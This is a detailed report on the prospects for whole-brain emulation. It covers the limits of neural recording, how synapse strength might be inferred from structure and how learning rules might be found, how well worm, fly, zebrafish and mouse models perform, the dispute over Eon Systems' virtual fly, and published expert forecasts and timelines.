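Getting the signals out of a living brain is harder than handling the data. At two bytes per sample, recording a whole human brain would produce about 34 terabytes per second, less than half the rate of a one-year scan of its wiring. Light can resolve single cells only in the outermost 1 to 1.5 millimetres of tissue, and a human brain is about 93 millimetres tall. With microscopes that scan point by point, recording more neurons also leaves less time for each one, which makes the signal noisier. Electrodes can reach deeper, but at 100 neurons per probe, covering the brain would take 860 million probes, which would destroy much of the tissue being recorded.

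Ultrasound travels further through tissue than light does. Researchers have built the first sensors that let ultrasound detect calcium in cells, but these take 3.5 seconds to reach half their full signal. The images also resolve only about 100 micrometres, which is much wider than a typical cell body. Zanichelli and colleagues think ultrasound might one day allow recordings of single cells throughout a brain as large as a mouse's, though not a human's.

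They conclude that for the human brain the trade-off between detail and coverage "appears fundamental rather than technological" and that a full recording is permanently out of reach. "Permanently" is hard to justify, since the argument covers only known methods. But this hardly matters for a 2039 deadline, because no method in development comes close to a full recording.

More money would also help less with recording activity than with mapping wiring. A project can cut a dead brain into slabs and image them on thousands of microscopes at once, but Boyden and Körding (2025) point out in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* that nobody can do this with a living brain.

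### Inferring activity from structure

The proposed way round this is to measure neurons' physical features and behaviour in small animals, then train a model to predict the behaviour from the features. Researchers would apply the model to scans of dead human tissue to predict the behaviour of neurons that nobody has recorded.

Boyden and Körding want to start with the worm. They argue that the existing datasets on its genes, wiring and activity are too small for a whole-worm model and hard to combine because they come from different worms. They propose activating neurons in a living worm, singly and in groups, while recording the rest, and then using expansion microscopy to map the wiring and molecules of the same animal. To test the model, researchers could remove an ion channel from both the model and a real worm and see whether their behaviour changed in the same way. They compare the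 task with simulating a microchip, but note that transistors come in a few types, while each neuron has many values of its own that must be measured.

The best evidence for the approach comes from the mouse. In 2021, Holler and colleagues measured the strength of connections in slices of the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, and then examined the synapses with an electron microscope. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the study found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. A wiring map contains the size of every synapse, so this relationship would supply trillions of the connection strengths an emulation needs without any recording of the living brain.

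It is less clear how far the result generalises. Strength depends partly on release probability, the chance that a spike makes the synapse release any transmitter. *Examining size–strength relationships at hippocampal synapses using an ultrastructural measurement* (Branco, Marra and Staras, 2010) describes this probability as critical to a synapse's strength but difficult to measure directly at single synapses. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* reviews older recordings from pairs of large neurons in the rat cortex. Connection strength in these recordings varied 20-fold but depended only weakly on how many synapses joined the two cells, and simulations suggested that release probability explained most of the variation. The recordings concern the number of synapses rather than their size, so they do not contradict the mouse result, but they are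 a reason not to estimate strength simply by counting synapses.

The relation between a connection's structure and its strength may differ in other parts of the nervous system. *Structure–function relation of the developing calyx of Held synapse in vivo* reports a possible mismatch between size and strength at a very large synapse in the brainstem. Fly researchers usually estimate a connection's strength by counting its synapses, but *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila* notes that two connections with equal counts can differ in strength. Measuring more connections is slow because the standard method records from two connected neurons at once. It usually captures only one or a few connections per cell, according to *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute to neuronal spike*.

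Schons calls inferring activity from structure "speculative" and surprisingly underexplored. He thinks studies costing tens of millions of dollars could establish which data this inference needs. But he warns that accurate models might require hundreds of molecular labels per neuron, and laboratories have managed only about 20.

The uncertainty is most serious for an emulation of a particular person. A generic emulation could use average values from many animals and tissue samples, if those values work together. But nobody could record more than a tiny share of a person's neurons before death, so nearly everything that makes that brain different would have to be visible in the preserved tissue.

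### How synapses change over time

An emulation that accurately reproduced a brain at one moment could not learn without rules for how the brain changes. Researchers understand the fast changes much better than the slow ones.

| Process | Time it takes | What researchers know |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron responds to its inputs | Milliseconds | Well-tested equations, though the necessary detail is disputed |
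| A synapse weakens or strengthens briefly with use | Milliseconds to seconds | Simple models fit experiments well |
| A synapse changes its strength lastingly | Minutes to hours | Models fit laboratory stimulation, but may not fit natural activity |
| Neurons form and remove synapses | Days to weeks | The least understood |

Many models of lasting change start from the idea, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, that a synapse grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity makes this more precise. If *d* is the time between a spike in the sending neuron and a spike in the receiving one, the change in the synapse's strength is

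Δw = A × e^(−d/τ) if the sending neuron fires first

Δw = −B × e^(−d/τ) if the receiving neuron fires first

where *A* and *B* set the largest possible changes and τ is here a few tens of milliseconds. The synapse therefore strengthens when it may have helped to cause a spike and weakens when its signal arrived too late.

This rule, with only three numbers, is too simple to explain why the effect depends on how often the pairs of spikes repeat, or why bursts of spikes act differently from single ones. Later models account for the combined effect of several spikes or calculate how much calcium enters the synapse. A Hebbian rule also needs a mechanism to limit it, because a stronger synapse makes the two neurons fire together more often, which strengthens the synapse further.

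The slower processes depend on chains of enzymes, gene activity and the production of new proteins. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs all influence these, but the simple models have no inputs for them.

### Why slow changes are hard to observe

Detailed imaging destroys the tissue, so researchers cannot measure the same synapse before and after learning. Scanning one animal before it learns a task and another afterwards would not help, because their synapses do not match. Even between genetically identical worms of the same age, as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ.

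Fluorescent tags let researchers follow the same synapses in living cells, though in much less detail. One such study, *The Stability of Glutamatergic Synapses Is Independent of Activity Level*, compared images taken 24 hours apart and found that synapses that disappeared had been smaller than those that survived. New synapses also started small.

*Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling* tested how far activity determines a synapse's size. The researchers compared pairs of synapses with the same activity history, measuring size by the brightness of a tagged protein. If activity alone controlled growth, the two synapses in a pair should have been about equally large. The correlation was only 0.23, or 0.25 when sizes were averaged over a day, so one synapse's size accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other's. An update rule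 that depends only on spikes would therefore miss much of what determines a synapse's size. The rest could be random or depend on something inside the synapse that the tag did not show.

### What an emulation would lack without the right rules

Without update rules, an emulation cannot form new long-term memories. Wrong rules might be harder to notice, because the emulation could behave normally at first. The LessWrong memo on emulation and AI, which gives this problem more attention than most sources do, compares the likely result to the effects of taking a drug for a long time. The emulated person would be recognisable but would learn differently and have altered emotions and personality. The memo also warns that faulty rules could push an emulation into states that no living brain can reach.

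Small errors can accumulate. If a learning rule strengthened every synapse by 1% too much each day, and nothing corrected this, the synapses would be about 38 times too strong after a year (1.01³⁶⁵ ≈ 38). Real brains have processes that pull activity back towards a normal level, and an emulation that included them might correct such an error. But those processes are slow, so they are among the least understood.

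Update rules for long-term learning are difficult to test because an error might appear only after months of simulated life. Researchers can check a neuron's response to a current in less than a second.

### What it might cost to find the rules

One possible method is to grow human neurons from stem cells in small wells and let them mature for one to three months. Researchers would then stimulate each sample in a particular way, preserve it after a chosen time, and stain it to measure its molecules. Preserving the cells kills them, so each sample gives only one measurement, at one moment. The LessWrong memo estimates that a measurement would cost $30 to $100, and that the whole programme would cost:

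| Measurements | Microscopes | Cost of a one-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 1 | About $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | About $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | $0.5 to $1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5 to $10 billion |
| 10 billion | 600,000 | $0.5 to $1 trillion |

An AI model drafted these figures, and they are at best right to within a factor of ten. A larger uncertainty is how many measurements the rules require, which nobody knows. Suppose there are 1,000 types of neuron, and researchers test each in 10 starting states, with 10 patterns of input, and measure the result at 10 times. That makes a million measurements, with no repeats. If the result also depends on the levels of two neuromodulators, and researchers test 10 levels of each, the number rises to 100 million. These two extra variables would raise the cost from about $100 million to between $5 billion and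 $10 billion, more than the lowest estimate for the microscopes to scan a human brain.

The total would be easier to justify if the experiments were needed only once. The memo argues that people differ mostly in their wiring rather than their update rules, so one set of rules could serve many emulations, though it acknowledges that genetic differences might require new experiments for each person. Neurons in a dish also lack a brain's normal inputs, sleep and hormones, so even a very large dataset might give the wrong rules for a living brain.

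The alternative is to calculate the rules by simulating the molecules inside a synapse. In one recent example, simulating about 1,000 molecules for 10 seconds took roughly 2,400 hours of processor time. Plasticity takes minutes to hours and involves many more molecules, so the memo estimates that one simulated measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million. A simulation records every moment instead of only the last, which might reduce the number of measurements needed by a factor of 10 to 100. Even so, with current software, simulation costs much more than experiments.

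### Whether simple rules would be enough

All these costs could be far lower if learning depends on only a few quantities, as Sandberg and Bostrom expected. Short-term plasticity is an encouraging precedent. A synapse uses many proteins to release transmitter, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that models that track little more than the remaining supply of transmitter fit the experiments well.

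Very different animals also seem to share some of the machinery. Boyden and Körding note that studies of the sea slug *Aplysia* revealed how enzymes called kinases regulate synapse strength, and that the same principle held in mammals. If the rules vary little between species, they may also vary little between types of neuron, which would reduce the number of measurements needed.

The weak correlation between synapses with the same history could support this view too. If much of the variation in synapse size is random, a brain must work despite it, and an emulation would only need to reproduce the right average change and amount of noise. But if the variation depends on molecules that nobody measured, a simple rule would treat meaningful differences as noise.

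Simple rules are more likely to be enough for an emulation that only has to learn than for one that has to remain a particular person. Many slightly different rules might allow a brain to acquire a skill, but each could change its memories and temperament differently over the years. A first test could use the worm, which learns to approach smells it has experienced with food. If a model with a few simple rules learned and forgot these associations at the same rate as real worms, including worms with altered neuropeptides, that would be good evidence that the missing chemistry can be summarised in a few numbers.

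## How well existing brain models predict real animals

The most direct way to judge a brain model is to compare it with a living animal. In a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, a researcher who is trying to simulate the worm *C. elegans* sets a demanding standard. A simulated worm should behave as a real one would from the same starting point, react the same way to a poke or a flash of light, and stay close to the real worm's behaviour over time.

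Researchers can judge a brain model by whether it predicts activity that its builders did not use to set its parameters, whether it still matches the animal when experimenters silence or activate neurons, whether it can learn, and whether it produces behaviour that nobody tuned it to produce.

Researchers build brain models in two main ways. Some start from a wiring map and add equations for the neurons. Others train an AI system to predict recordings of brain activity, usually without using the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues rated published models from 0 to 3 on ten features, and none scored highly on all ten.

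### The worm

The worm should be the easiest case, because it has about 300 neurons and an ordinary computer can run a detailed model of them. In 2004, a team at Hiroshima University released a model of the worm's movement circuits that reacted to a virtual poke on the head. That reaction was no test of the model, because the team had tuned the model to produce it. According to Asterisk, the team had the wiring but not the neurons' electrical properties, so they used machine learning to find values that gave the right reaction.

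OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm. It offers neuron models at several levels of detail and connects them to a simulated body. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project took many values from other species. Its virtual worm can crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so touch has no effect on the brain. Following a smell, seeking a preferred temperature and learning remain goals.

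A later model, BAAIWorm (2024), closes this loop. It simulates 136 neurons in detail, including 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm approaches a chemical along a zigzag path, as real worms do.

The builders compared five of the model's neurons with electrode recordings. They also calculated the correlation between the activity of each pair of neurons in the network, and compared these correlations with recordings from real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 (√0.076) on a scale from −1 to 1. That is a large error for a model whose builders had adjusted its synapses to reproduce the recorded activity. Removing synapses or gap junctions from the model impaired its forward movement, but this doesn't show that a real worm with the same damage would move the same way.

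Part of the difficulty is that signals in the worm often do not follow its wiring, as the 2023 experiment on 23,433 pairs of neurons showed. Many of the fast signals in that experiment depended on the packets that neurons use to release neuropeptides. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes neuropeptides.

No worm model has passed a test of memory either. *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, a post on LessWrong, describes a test that would be hard to fake. Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond differently to the same stimulus, then scan and simulate each worm. If each simulated worm responded as its original had learned to, the scan must have captured the memory. The simulated worms should also be able to learn new responses. Researchers cannot run this test on existing models, because the models' builders do not read connection strengths from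 individual worms, and the strengths do not change as the model runs.

### What "more than 90% accurate" means for the fly

The fruit fly model behind most recent claims has performed much better. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain as integrate-and-fire neurons. When one neuron spikes, the voltage of each neuron it connects to changes in proportion to

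sign × number of synapses × W

The sign is positive if the neuron's transmitter excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them. *W*, the effect of a single synapse, is the same throughout the brain and is the only number the researchers tuned. They chose it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times per second made the motor neuron MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. All other values came from the wiring map or earlier work on flies.

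Because of this tuning, MN9's response to sugar is not a prediction, but it does depend on the wiring. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them when the wiring was correct.

The best-known accuracy figure comes from a separate test, in which the researchers used the model to predict whether activating each of 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding region would make MN9 fire. They then used light to activate each type in ten real flies and watched whether the proboscis moved.

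| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types do nothing to the proboscis, so someone who always guessed "no movement" would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. A fairer score averages the model's success on the two kinds of neuron:

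(10/14 + 91/92) / 2 = 85%

Always guessing "no movement" scores 50% on this measure, so the model has predictive power. However, it missed 4 of the 14 types that move the proboscis. With stronger simulated activation, it made five more false predictions of movement, which would lower the simple accuracy to about 91%.

Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, also report that 91% of 164 predictions of several kinds were correct. If the 164 include the 106, about 83% of the other 58 were correct.

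All these percentages are for yes-or-no questions about a few well-studied circuits, so they do not mean that the model reproduces 90% of a fly's brain activity or behaviour. Shiu and colleagues write that the model's exact firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Even the strongest sugar signal they tried activated only 455 neurons, or 0.4% of the total.

Some of the errors show what the model lacks. In living flies, activating a cell type called Phantom extends the proboscis. Phantom inhibits a second cell type, which in turn inhibits neurons that drive MN9, so Shiu and colleagues suggest that activating Phantom frees those neurons from inhibition. In the model, neurons fire only when something activates them, so there is no inhibition to remove. The model, which does not include neuropeptides, also failed to predict the role of a cell type called Usnea. When the researchers disabled,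 only in Usnea, a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

Other results are more impressive because the researchers had not tuned the model for them. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons with an unknown role in feeding would suppress the response to weak sugar but not strong sugar, and experiments confirmed this. With *W* still set for feeding, simulated touch on the antennae activated the neurons known to control antennal grooming.

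### Circuits with a known task

Wiring is more informative when researchers also know what a circuit is for. Lappalainen et al. (2024) built a model of the fly's visual system with about 45,000 neurons of 64 types (described in Zanichelli et al.). They fixed which neurons connect and whether each connection excites or inhibits, then trained the remaining values, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds, until the network could detect the speed and direction of movement in film clips.

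The model reproduced known properties of real cells, including the preference of certain neurons for movement in one direction, even though its training used no recordings of neurons. This result depended strongly on the model having the right connections and the right sign (excitatory or inhibitory) for each.

A zebrafish study gives similar evidence from a vertebrate. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons in one young fish's brainstem, which helps hold the eyes still, and built a simple model from the map. The model correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position varied across each group of neurons in recordings from 20 other fish.

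Both studies are good evidence that knowing the wiring can make up for some missing recordings. They are less encouraging for a whole human brain, because the method needs a task to train on. Detecting motion and holding the eyes still are easy to define, but nobody can specify the task of most circuits in the human cortex.

### Eon's fly in a simulated body

In early March 2026, the San Francisco startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. A couple of days later its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly", as *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it "a copy of a biological brain", according to Wright, in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*

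Wright also reports that Eon says the virtual neurons' firing matches a real fly's with 95% accuracy. That figure probably comes from the test of 106 cell types, in which the model was right about 101. If so, it measures how often the model correctly predicted proboscis movement, not how well it reproduces firing.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a much more cautious account. The team, which includes Shiu, combined his brain model and the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues with an existing simulated body that has 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program repeats four steps:

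1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Virtual dust, for example, activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates the resulting spikes.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into simple commands. Two types of neuron control turning, another sets the walking speed, and MN9 controls feeding.
4. The body carries out the commands, which changes what the fly senses next.

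The brain model relies on separate controllers to move the legs. These controllers were trained to imitate the walking of real flies. Eon's model leaves out the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. In a real fly, over 1,000 neurons carry commands to it from the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues put the nerve cord at about 33,000 of the 166,000 neurons in a male fly's central nervous system, which researchers finished mapping in 2025.

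Critics objected to the evidence and to the word "upload". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain could control the body without a nerve cord, where the data and the write-up were, and whether the model showed known signs of working memory, such as the activity pattern that tracks which way a fly's head is pointing. The Decoder points out that Eon had published code for the brain model, which was based on Shiu's 2024 paper, but not for the new part, the model's connection to the body.

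The most telling response to Eon's announcement was an experiment in which a network based on a worm's wiring controls a simulated fly's body. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and colleagues posted the paper, *The digital sphinx*, about two weeks after the announcement, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. They placed a trainable network between the worm's wiring and the fly's body, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for coming closer to a goal, until the body walked like a fly.

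A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot encode six-legged walking, and the trained part must have supplied it. Realistic walking is therefore no evidence that the brain model behind it is correct. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) had already trained an ordinary artificial neural network to make a simulated fly walk and fly realistically without a brain model.

This criticism applies only partly to Eon's fly. Eon chose output neurons that experiments had linked to the corresponding behaviours, whereas Brunton's team let training find any connection that worked. The decision to groom or eat does pass through the fly's wiring. But Shiu and colleagues had already tested those two responses without a body, and Eon set the strength of the links between brain and body by hand.

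Eon concedes most of these points in its own account. It describes the work as an integration of published components, calls the visual input "decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour, and lists learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger as largely missing. It also says the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour. This description is fair, but it contradicts the claim that the company has uploaded a fly.

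Eon could help settle what the brain model contributes by shuffling the wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did, and checking whether the virtual fly still finds and eats the banana. Eon reports no such test in its account. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded to the dispute by calling for agreed definitions and success criteria. Eon says it is drafting its own framework for measuring how faithful an emulation is.

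### Models trained on recordings

The second approach skips the wiring. Researchers record an animal's neurons, often while showing it images, and train an AI model to predict the activity that comes next:

predicted r(t+1) = F(r(t), r(t−1), …, s(t))

Here *r* is the recorded activity, *s* is what the animal sees or hears, and *F* is a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its predictions are close to the recordings. The model is a simulation in the strict sense, not an emulation, because its parameters do not correspond to synapses.

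Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings of neural activity from 284 worms, trained several kinds of neural network on the first half of each recording, and tested them on the second half. The predictions stayed accurate for 20 to 30 time steps of 0.7 seconds each, or up to about 20 seconds.

For the type of network that benefited most from extra data, each doubling cut the error by a factor of 1.57. Thirty times as much data would therefore cut it about ninefold (30 is about 2⁴·⁹, and 1.57⁴·⁹ ≈ 9). On this basis, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that good predictions over 180 steps, only about two minutes, would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. The estimate assumes that the trend continues and that the length of a good prediction grows as the error shrinks.

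ZAPBench, a 2025 benchmark, applies the same test to a zebrafish larva. It contains two hours of activity from about 70,000 neurons in one fish, recorded about once per second. The fish's head was fixed, but its attempts to swim changed the images it saw. The recording covers nine conditions, such as flashing lights and moving stripes. Researchers train their models on 70% of the data, from eight of the conditions, and test them on the rest, including the ninth condition, which the models have never encountered. The score is the average size of the error:

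error = average of |predicted activity − real activity|

A model by Immer and colleagues (2025) works on video of the brain instead of on separate neurons. It predicted activity better than models of separate neurons when given a short stretch of past activity, and about as well when given a longer one. In the ninth condition, it did better one step ahead than further into the future. Training it first on two other fish did not help, though Zanichelli and colleagues caution against concluding much from one failed attempt.

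A perfect score on ZAPBench would still leave most of the brain's signalling unexplained, because activity in the fish's fastest neurons changes about a hundred times faster than the recording can capture. The model also has no body and does not calculate how the fish would swim.

The best-known mouse model comes from the laboratory of Andreas Tolias, now at Stanford. The lab recorded neurons in the visual cortex while mice watched hours of action films. The resulting model, which Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* calls a digital twin, can predict how the neurons will respond to new images and videos.

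Researchers then applied the model to more than 70,000 neurons in the MICrONS dataset. According to The Debrief, it predicted the neurons' anatomical types, features of their dendrites and patterns in their connections, although it had not been trained on anatomy. This means that a neuron's responses carry information about its shape and wiring. But an emulation built from dead tissue would have to do the reverse and predict responses from structure. The result also covers only neurons involved in vision.

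According to Stanford's *The Enigma Project*, Tolias's group is training larger models, with about a billion parameters, on neural activity, images and behaviour together. Such models could eventually predict both an animal's neural activity and its behaviour.

### Predicting human brain scans

Nobody can record tens of thousands of neurons from a healthy person, so human models use scans taken from outside the head. In March 2026, Meta released a model that predicts how the brain responds to complex stimuli (Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2*). Meta is also paying for a data collection effort called the Digital Brain Project, which is separate from Stanford's project of nearly the same name. The Rothschild Hospital Foundation (2026) in France, which coordinates Meta's project, has selected nine research groups to record people's brain activity and will give each $500,000.

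The Stanford Digital Brain Project, announced in November 2026, plans to collect about 14,000 hours of data from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary are funding it, with further money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai, and that Stanford would not disclose the amount. The project's MRI scanner locates brain activity to within about a millimetre, and its magnetic sensors time it to within about a millisecond.

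The team plans to test the model on conditions and outside datasets it was not trained on, and to compare it with simpler models. The project's boldest idea is what the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute calls the super-resolution hypothesis. The team proposes that a model that has to match both kinds of scan and people's detailed behaviour will describe brain activity in finer detail than the scans do, rivalling what electrodes inside the brain could record.

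The Transmitter reports that questions remain about the project's feasibility and scientific usefulness. One reason for doubt is that many different patterns of neural firing can produce the same brain scan. This also limited what the Digital Twin Brain's match to scans could prove. Behavioural data can rule out some of these patterns, but nobody knows how many.

An experiment on flies gives a rough idea of how well a model trained on behaviour can predict neural activity. Cowley and colleagues (2024) filmed 459 pairs of courting flies, silencing one of 23 types of visual neuron in the males of each group. They trained a model with one unit for each type to predict the male's movements and song from what he saw. When the data came from males with a silenced type, they switched off the matching unit. They used no neural recordings in training, but the model's units still had a correlation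 of 0.35 with the activity of real neurons, so behaviour does contain information about neurons. However, a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation, and the researchers had help from silencing neurons, which Stanford cannot do in its volunteers. Stanford will have scans as well as behaviour, though.

### Why a coarse model might be useful sooner

The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* argues that collective patterns of activity describe much of what a brain does. Researchers can find the same patterns in different samples of a brain's neurons, and the patterns are similar across individuals and often across related tasks. If so, a model can learn them from partial recordings of many brains, without data on every neuron.

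Such a model would need no wiring map or update rules, and collecting the data for it would not kill the volunteers. Even an inaccurate model could be useful, for instance by predicting how patients with a brain disorder would respond to a treatment. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that these models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. It describes an article in which Brunton and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault debate whether models that predict brain activity can also explain it, and whether explaining it requires a model of the body.

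Good predictions may be enough for medicine, but a model that had to do a person's job would need to behave sensibly for weeks in situations absent from its training data. The worm and zebrafish results are discouraging because the models' predictions get worse within seconds or minutes, even under familiar laboratory conditions. Human brain scans average over many neurons, so they may be easier to predict, but they are also less useful for predicting what the person will do next.

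The table compares the main models on the four questions.

| Model | Predicts new activity | Matches animals after interventions | Learns | Shows behaviour nobody tuned it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, BAAIWorm | Little evidence | No comparison with damaged worms | No | No |
| Fly, Shiu and colleagues | Yes, which neurons respond to tastes | Yes, for most cell types tested | No | Partly: activity in the grooming circuit |
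| Fly, Eon Systems | No new evidence | No new evidence | No | No |
| Zebrafish, models on ZAPBench | Yes, for short periods | Tests cover new stimuli only | No | Has no behaviour |
| Mouse visual cortex | Yes, for new images and videos | Tests cover new stimuli only | No | Has no behaviour |

Models built from wiring have an advantage in predicting the effects of interventions, such as silencing a neuron. In Shiu's model each unit stands for a particular neuron, so researchers can silence it in both the model and the fly. A model trained only on recordings may not have learned which neurons drive which, so it could predict ordinary activity well and still be wrong about the effect of silencing one. Cowley and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training their model on data from animals with silenced neurons, but collecting that data takes many experiments on living animals.

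Models trained on recordings are better for predicting activity across many neurons at once, which Shiu's model does not attempt. Neither approach has yet produced a model that keeps learning while it runs, as an animal does.

Researchers may soon be able to combine the two approaches in the ZAPBench fish. They have imaged the same animal's brain with electron microscopes, and in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected its wiring map within about a year. Modellers could then add the wiring to a model trained on the recordings and measure how much the error falls. A large drop would show that the wiring holds information missing from the two hours of recording. If the error hardly changed, the recordings could already contain what matters at that speed, or modellers might not yet know how to use the map.

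## Expert forecasts and the record of past ones

Nobody has yet emulated even a worm, so every date for a human emulation is partly guesswork. Published central estimates run from the early 2030s to 2125. The forecasters use different methods and often have different kinds of emulation in mind.

### Sandberg's model

Sandberg published the most explicit calculation in 2014. He assumed that a human emulation arrives once researchers have enough computing power, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Since nobody knows when any of these will come, he gave each a range of possible dates and had a computer draw 100,000 random combinations, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. In each one,

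arrival = the latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

To find the hardware date, the program picks how much biological detail an emulation needs, usually something close to neurons with their ion channels. This determines how much computing power the emulation requires. It then picks a budget between $1 million and $1 billion and a possible future path for the price of computing. The hardware date is the year in which that budget buys enough computing power to run one emulation in real time.

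For the other two dates, the program picks a year between 2014 and 2044 for serious work on scanning whole brains to start. Scanning succeeds about ten years later, with a standard deviation of ten years. The date for the neuroscience, which he considered the hardest part to forecast, has a standard deviation of 30 years.

He ran the model with three versions of the price of computing:

| Price of computing | Middle half of dates | Median | Chance before 2040 | Hardware never good enough |
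|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls, then levels off (main version) | 2053 to 2080 | 2064 | 2.4% | 20% of scenarios |
| The same, with older price data | 2047 to 2074 | 2059 | 10% | 51% of scenarios |
| Falls at a steady rate | 2101 to 2129 | 2115 | Not given | Does not apply |

The dates and the chances of an emulation before 2040 are conditional on one eventually arriving. The steady rate gives the latest dates because it follows the long-term trend and leaves out the faster progress after 2000.

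Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of scenarios in the main version, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. That order now looks wrong, because existing supercomputers are already close to the computing power an emulation needs if five compartments per neuron are enough. Without the hardware requirement, Sandberg's remaining assumptions give roughly a 20% chance of an emulation before 2040.

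But those assumptions also allow industrial-scale brain scanning to start as early as 2014, and it has not started yet. If it starts at a random time between 2027 and 2044, the chance of emulating a human brain before 2040 falls to about 5%. This estimate is rough, since Sandberg described his model's inputs as largely his own guesses.

Sandberg's model also omits the cost of the scan, which now looks larger than the cost of the computer it does include. Alstott (2014) warned in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that most forecasts cover only a fraction of the technologies emulation depends on, and that slow progress in a neglected one could hold up the rest. Recording from living brains is a good candidate for such a bottleneck, because the model does not treat it as a separate requirement.

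### What neuroscientists expect

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, conducted between August and October 2024. Of the respondents, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that would "replicate the internal causal structure of the original brain so closely" that nobody could tell its responses from those of the original.

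The researchers then asked by which year an emulation of at least one worm, one mouse and one human would have existed. Participants gave the years for which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident. The median answers were:

| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

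The typical participant doubts that anyone will have emulated a worm by 2039, and gives a human emulation less than a 10% chance before 2075. The human dates are imprecise because participants had to choose from a fixed list of years. The list jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so an answer of 2125 could mean anything from about 2110 to 2137.

Only 10.3% of participants gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening. Participants overall were less sure that dead tissue holds enough information. The median participant gave a 40% chance that an emulation based on a perfectly preserved brain and recordings from other animals of the same species could in theory reproduce the original's long-term memories. The median estimate rose to 62% if the recordings came from the same brain. The 40% estimate is more relevant because nobody knows how to record a whole human brain.

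Response rates were low, at 12.1% for the memory researchers and 7.3% for the others, and only 230 people finished the survey. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasm for emulation probably did not determine who replied. A bigger weakness is that neuroscientists have no special knowledge of how fast microscopes, software or budgets will improve, so their answers are better evidence about how hard the biology is than about when a brain could be emulated.

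### Schons and the Allen Institute

Schons bases his 2026 forecast on cost trends and conversations with researchers. He expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or another animal with under a million neurons between 2029 and 2034. He thinks this would cost about $100 million, mostly for recording and scanning the same animals on an industrial scale. For comparison, the combined recording and wiring data from one zebrafish larva have cost more than $10 million since 2019.

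If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic. He says the mouse emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, and the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would push it as late as the late 2090s.

The estimate of tens of billions of dollars for a complete emulation is hard to reconcile with his figure of about $100 billion for the first human wiring map alone. The $100 billion figure is based on current prices, so mapping would need to become several times cheaper by the 2040s for the estimate to hold.

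In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute wrote that human emulation is "likely a few decades away" and repeated the estimate of three to eight years for a fly or zebrafish. The article agrees with Schons but adds little independent evidence, because it summarises the 2025 report that Schons led and the institute's Anton Arkhipov co-wrote.

### Forecasting websites

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts. The community's estimate for its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073 after 173 people had taken part. The range was January 2042 to 2207, so even its early end falls after the late 2030s.

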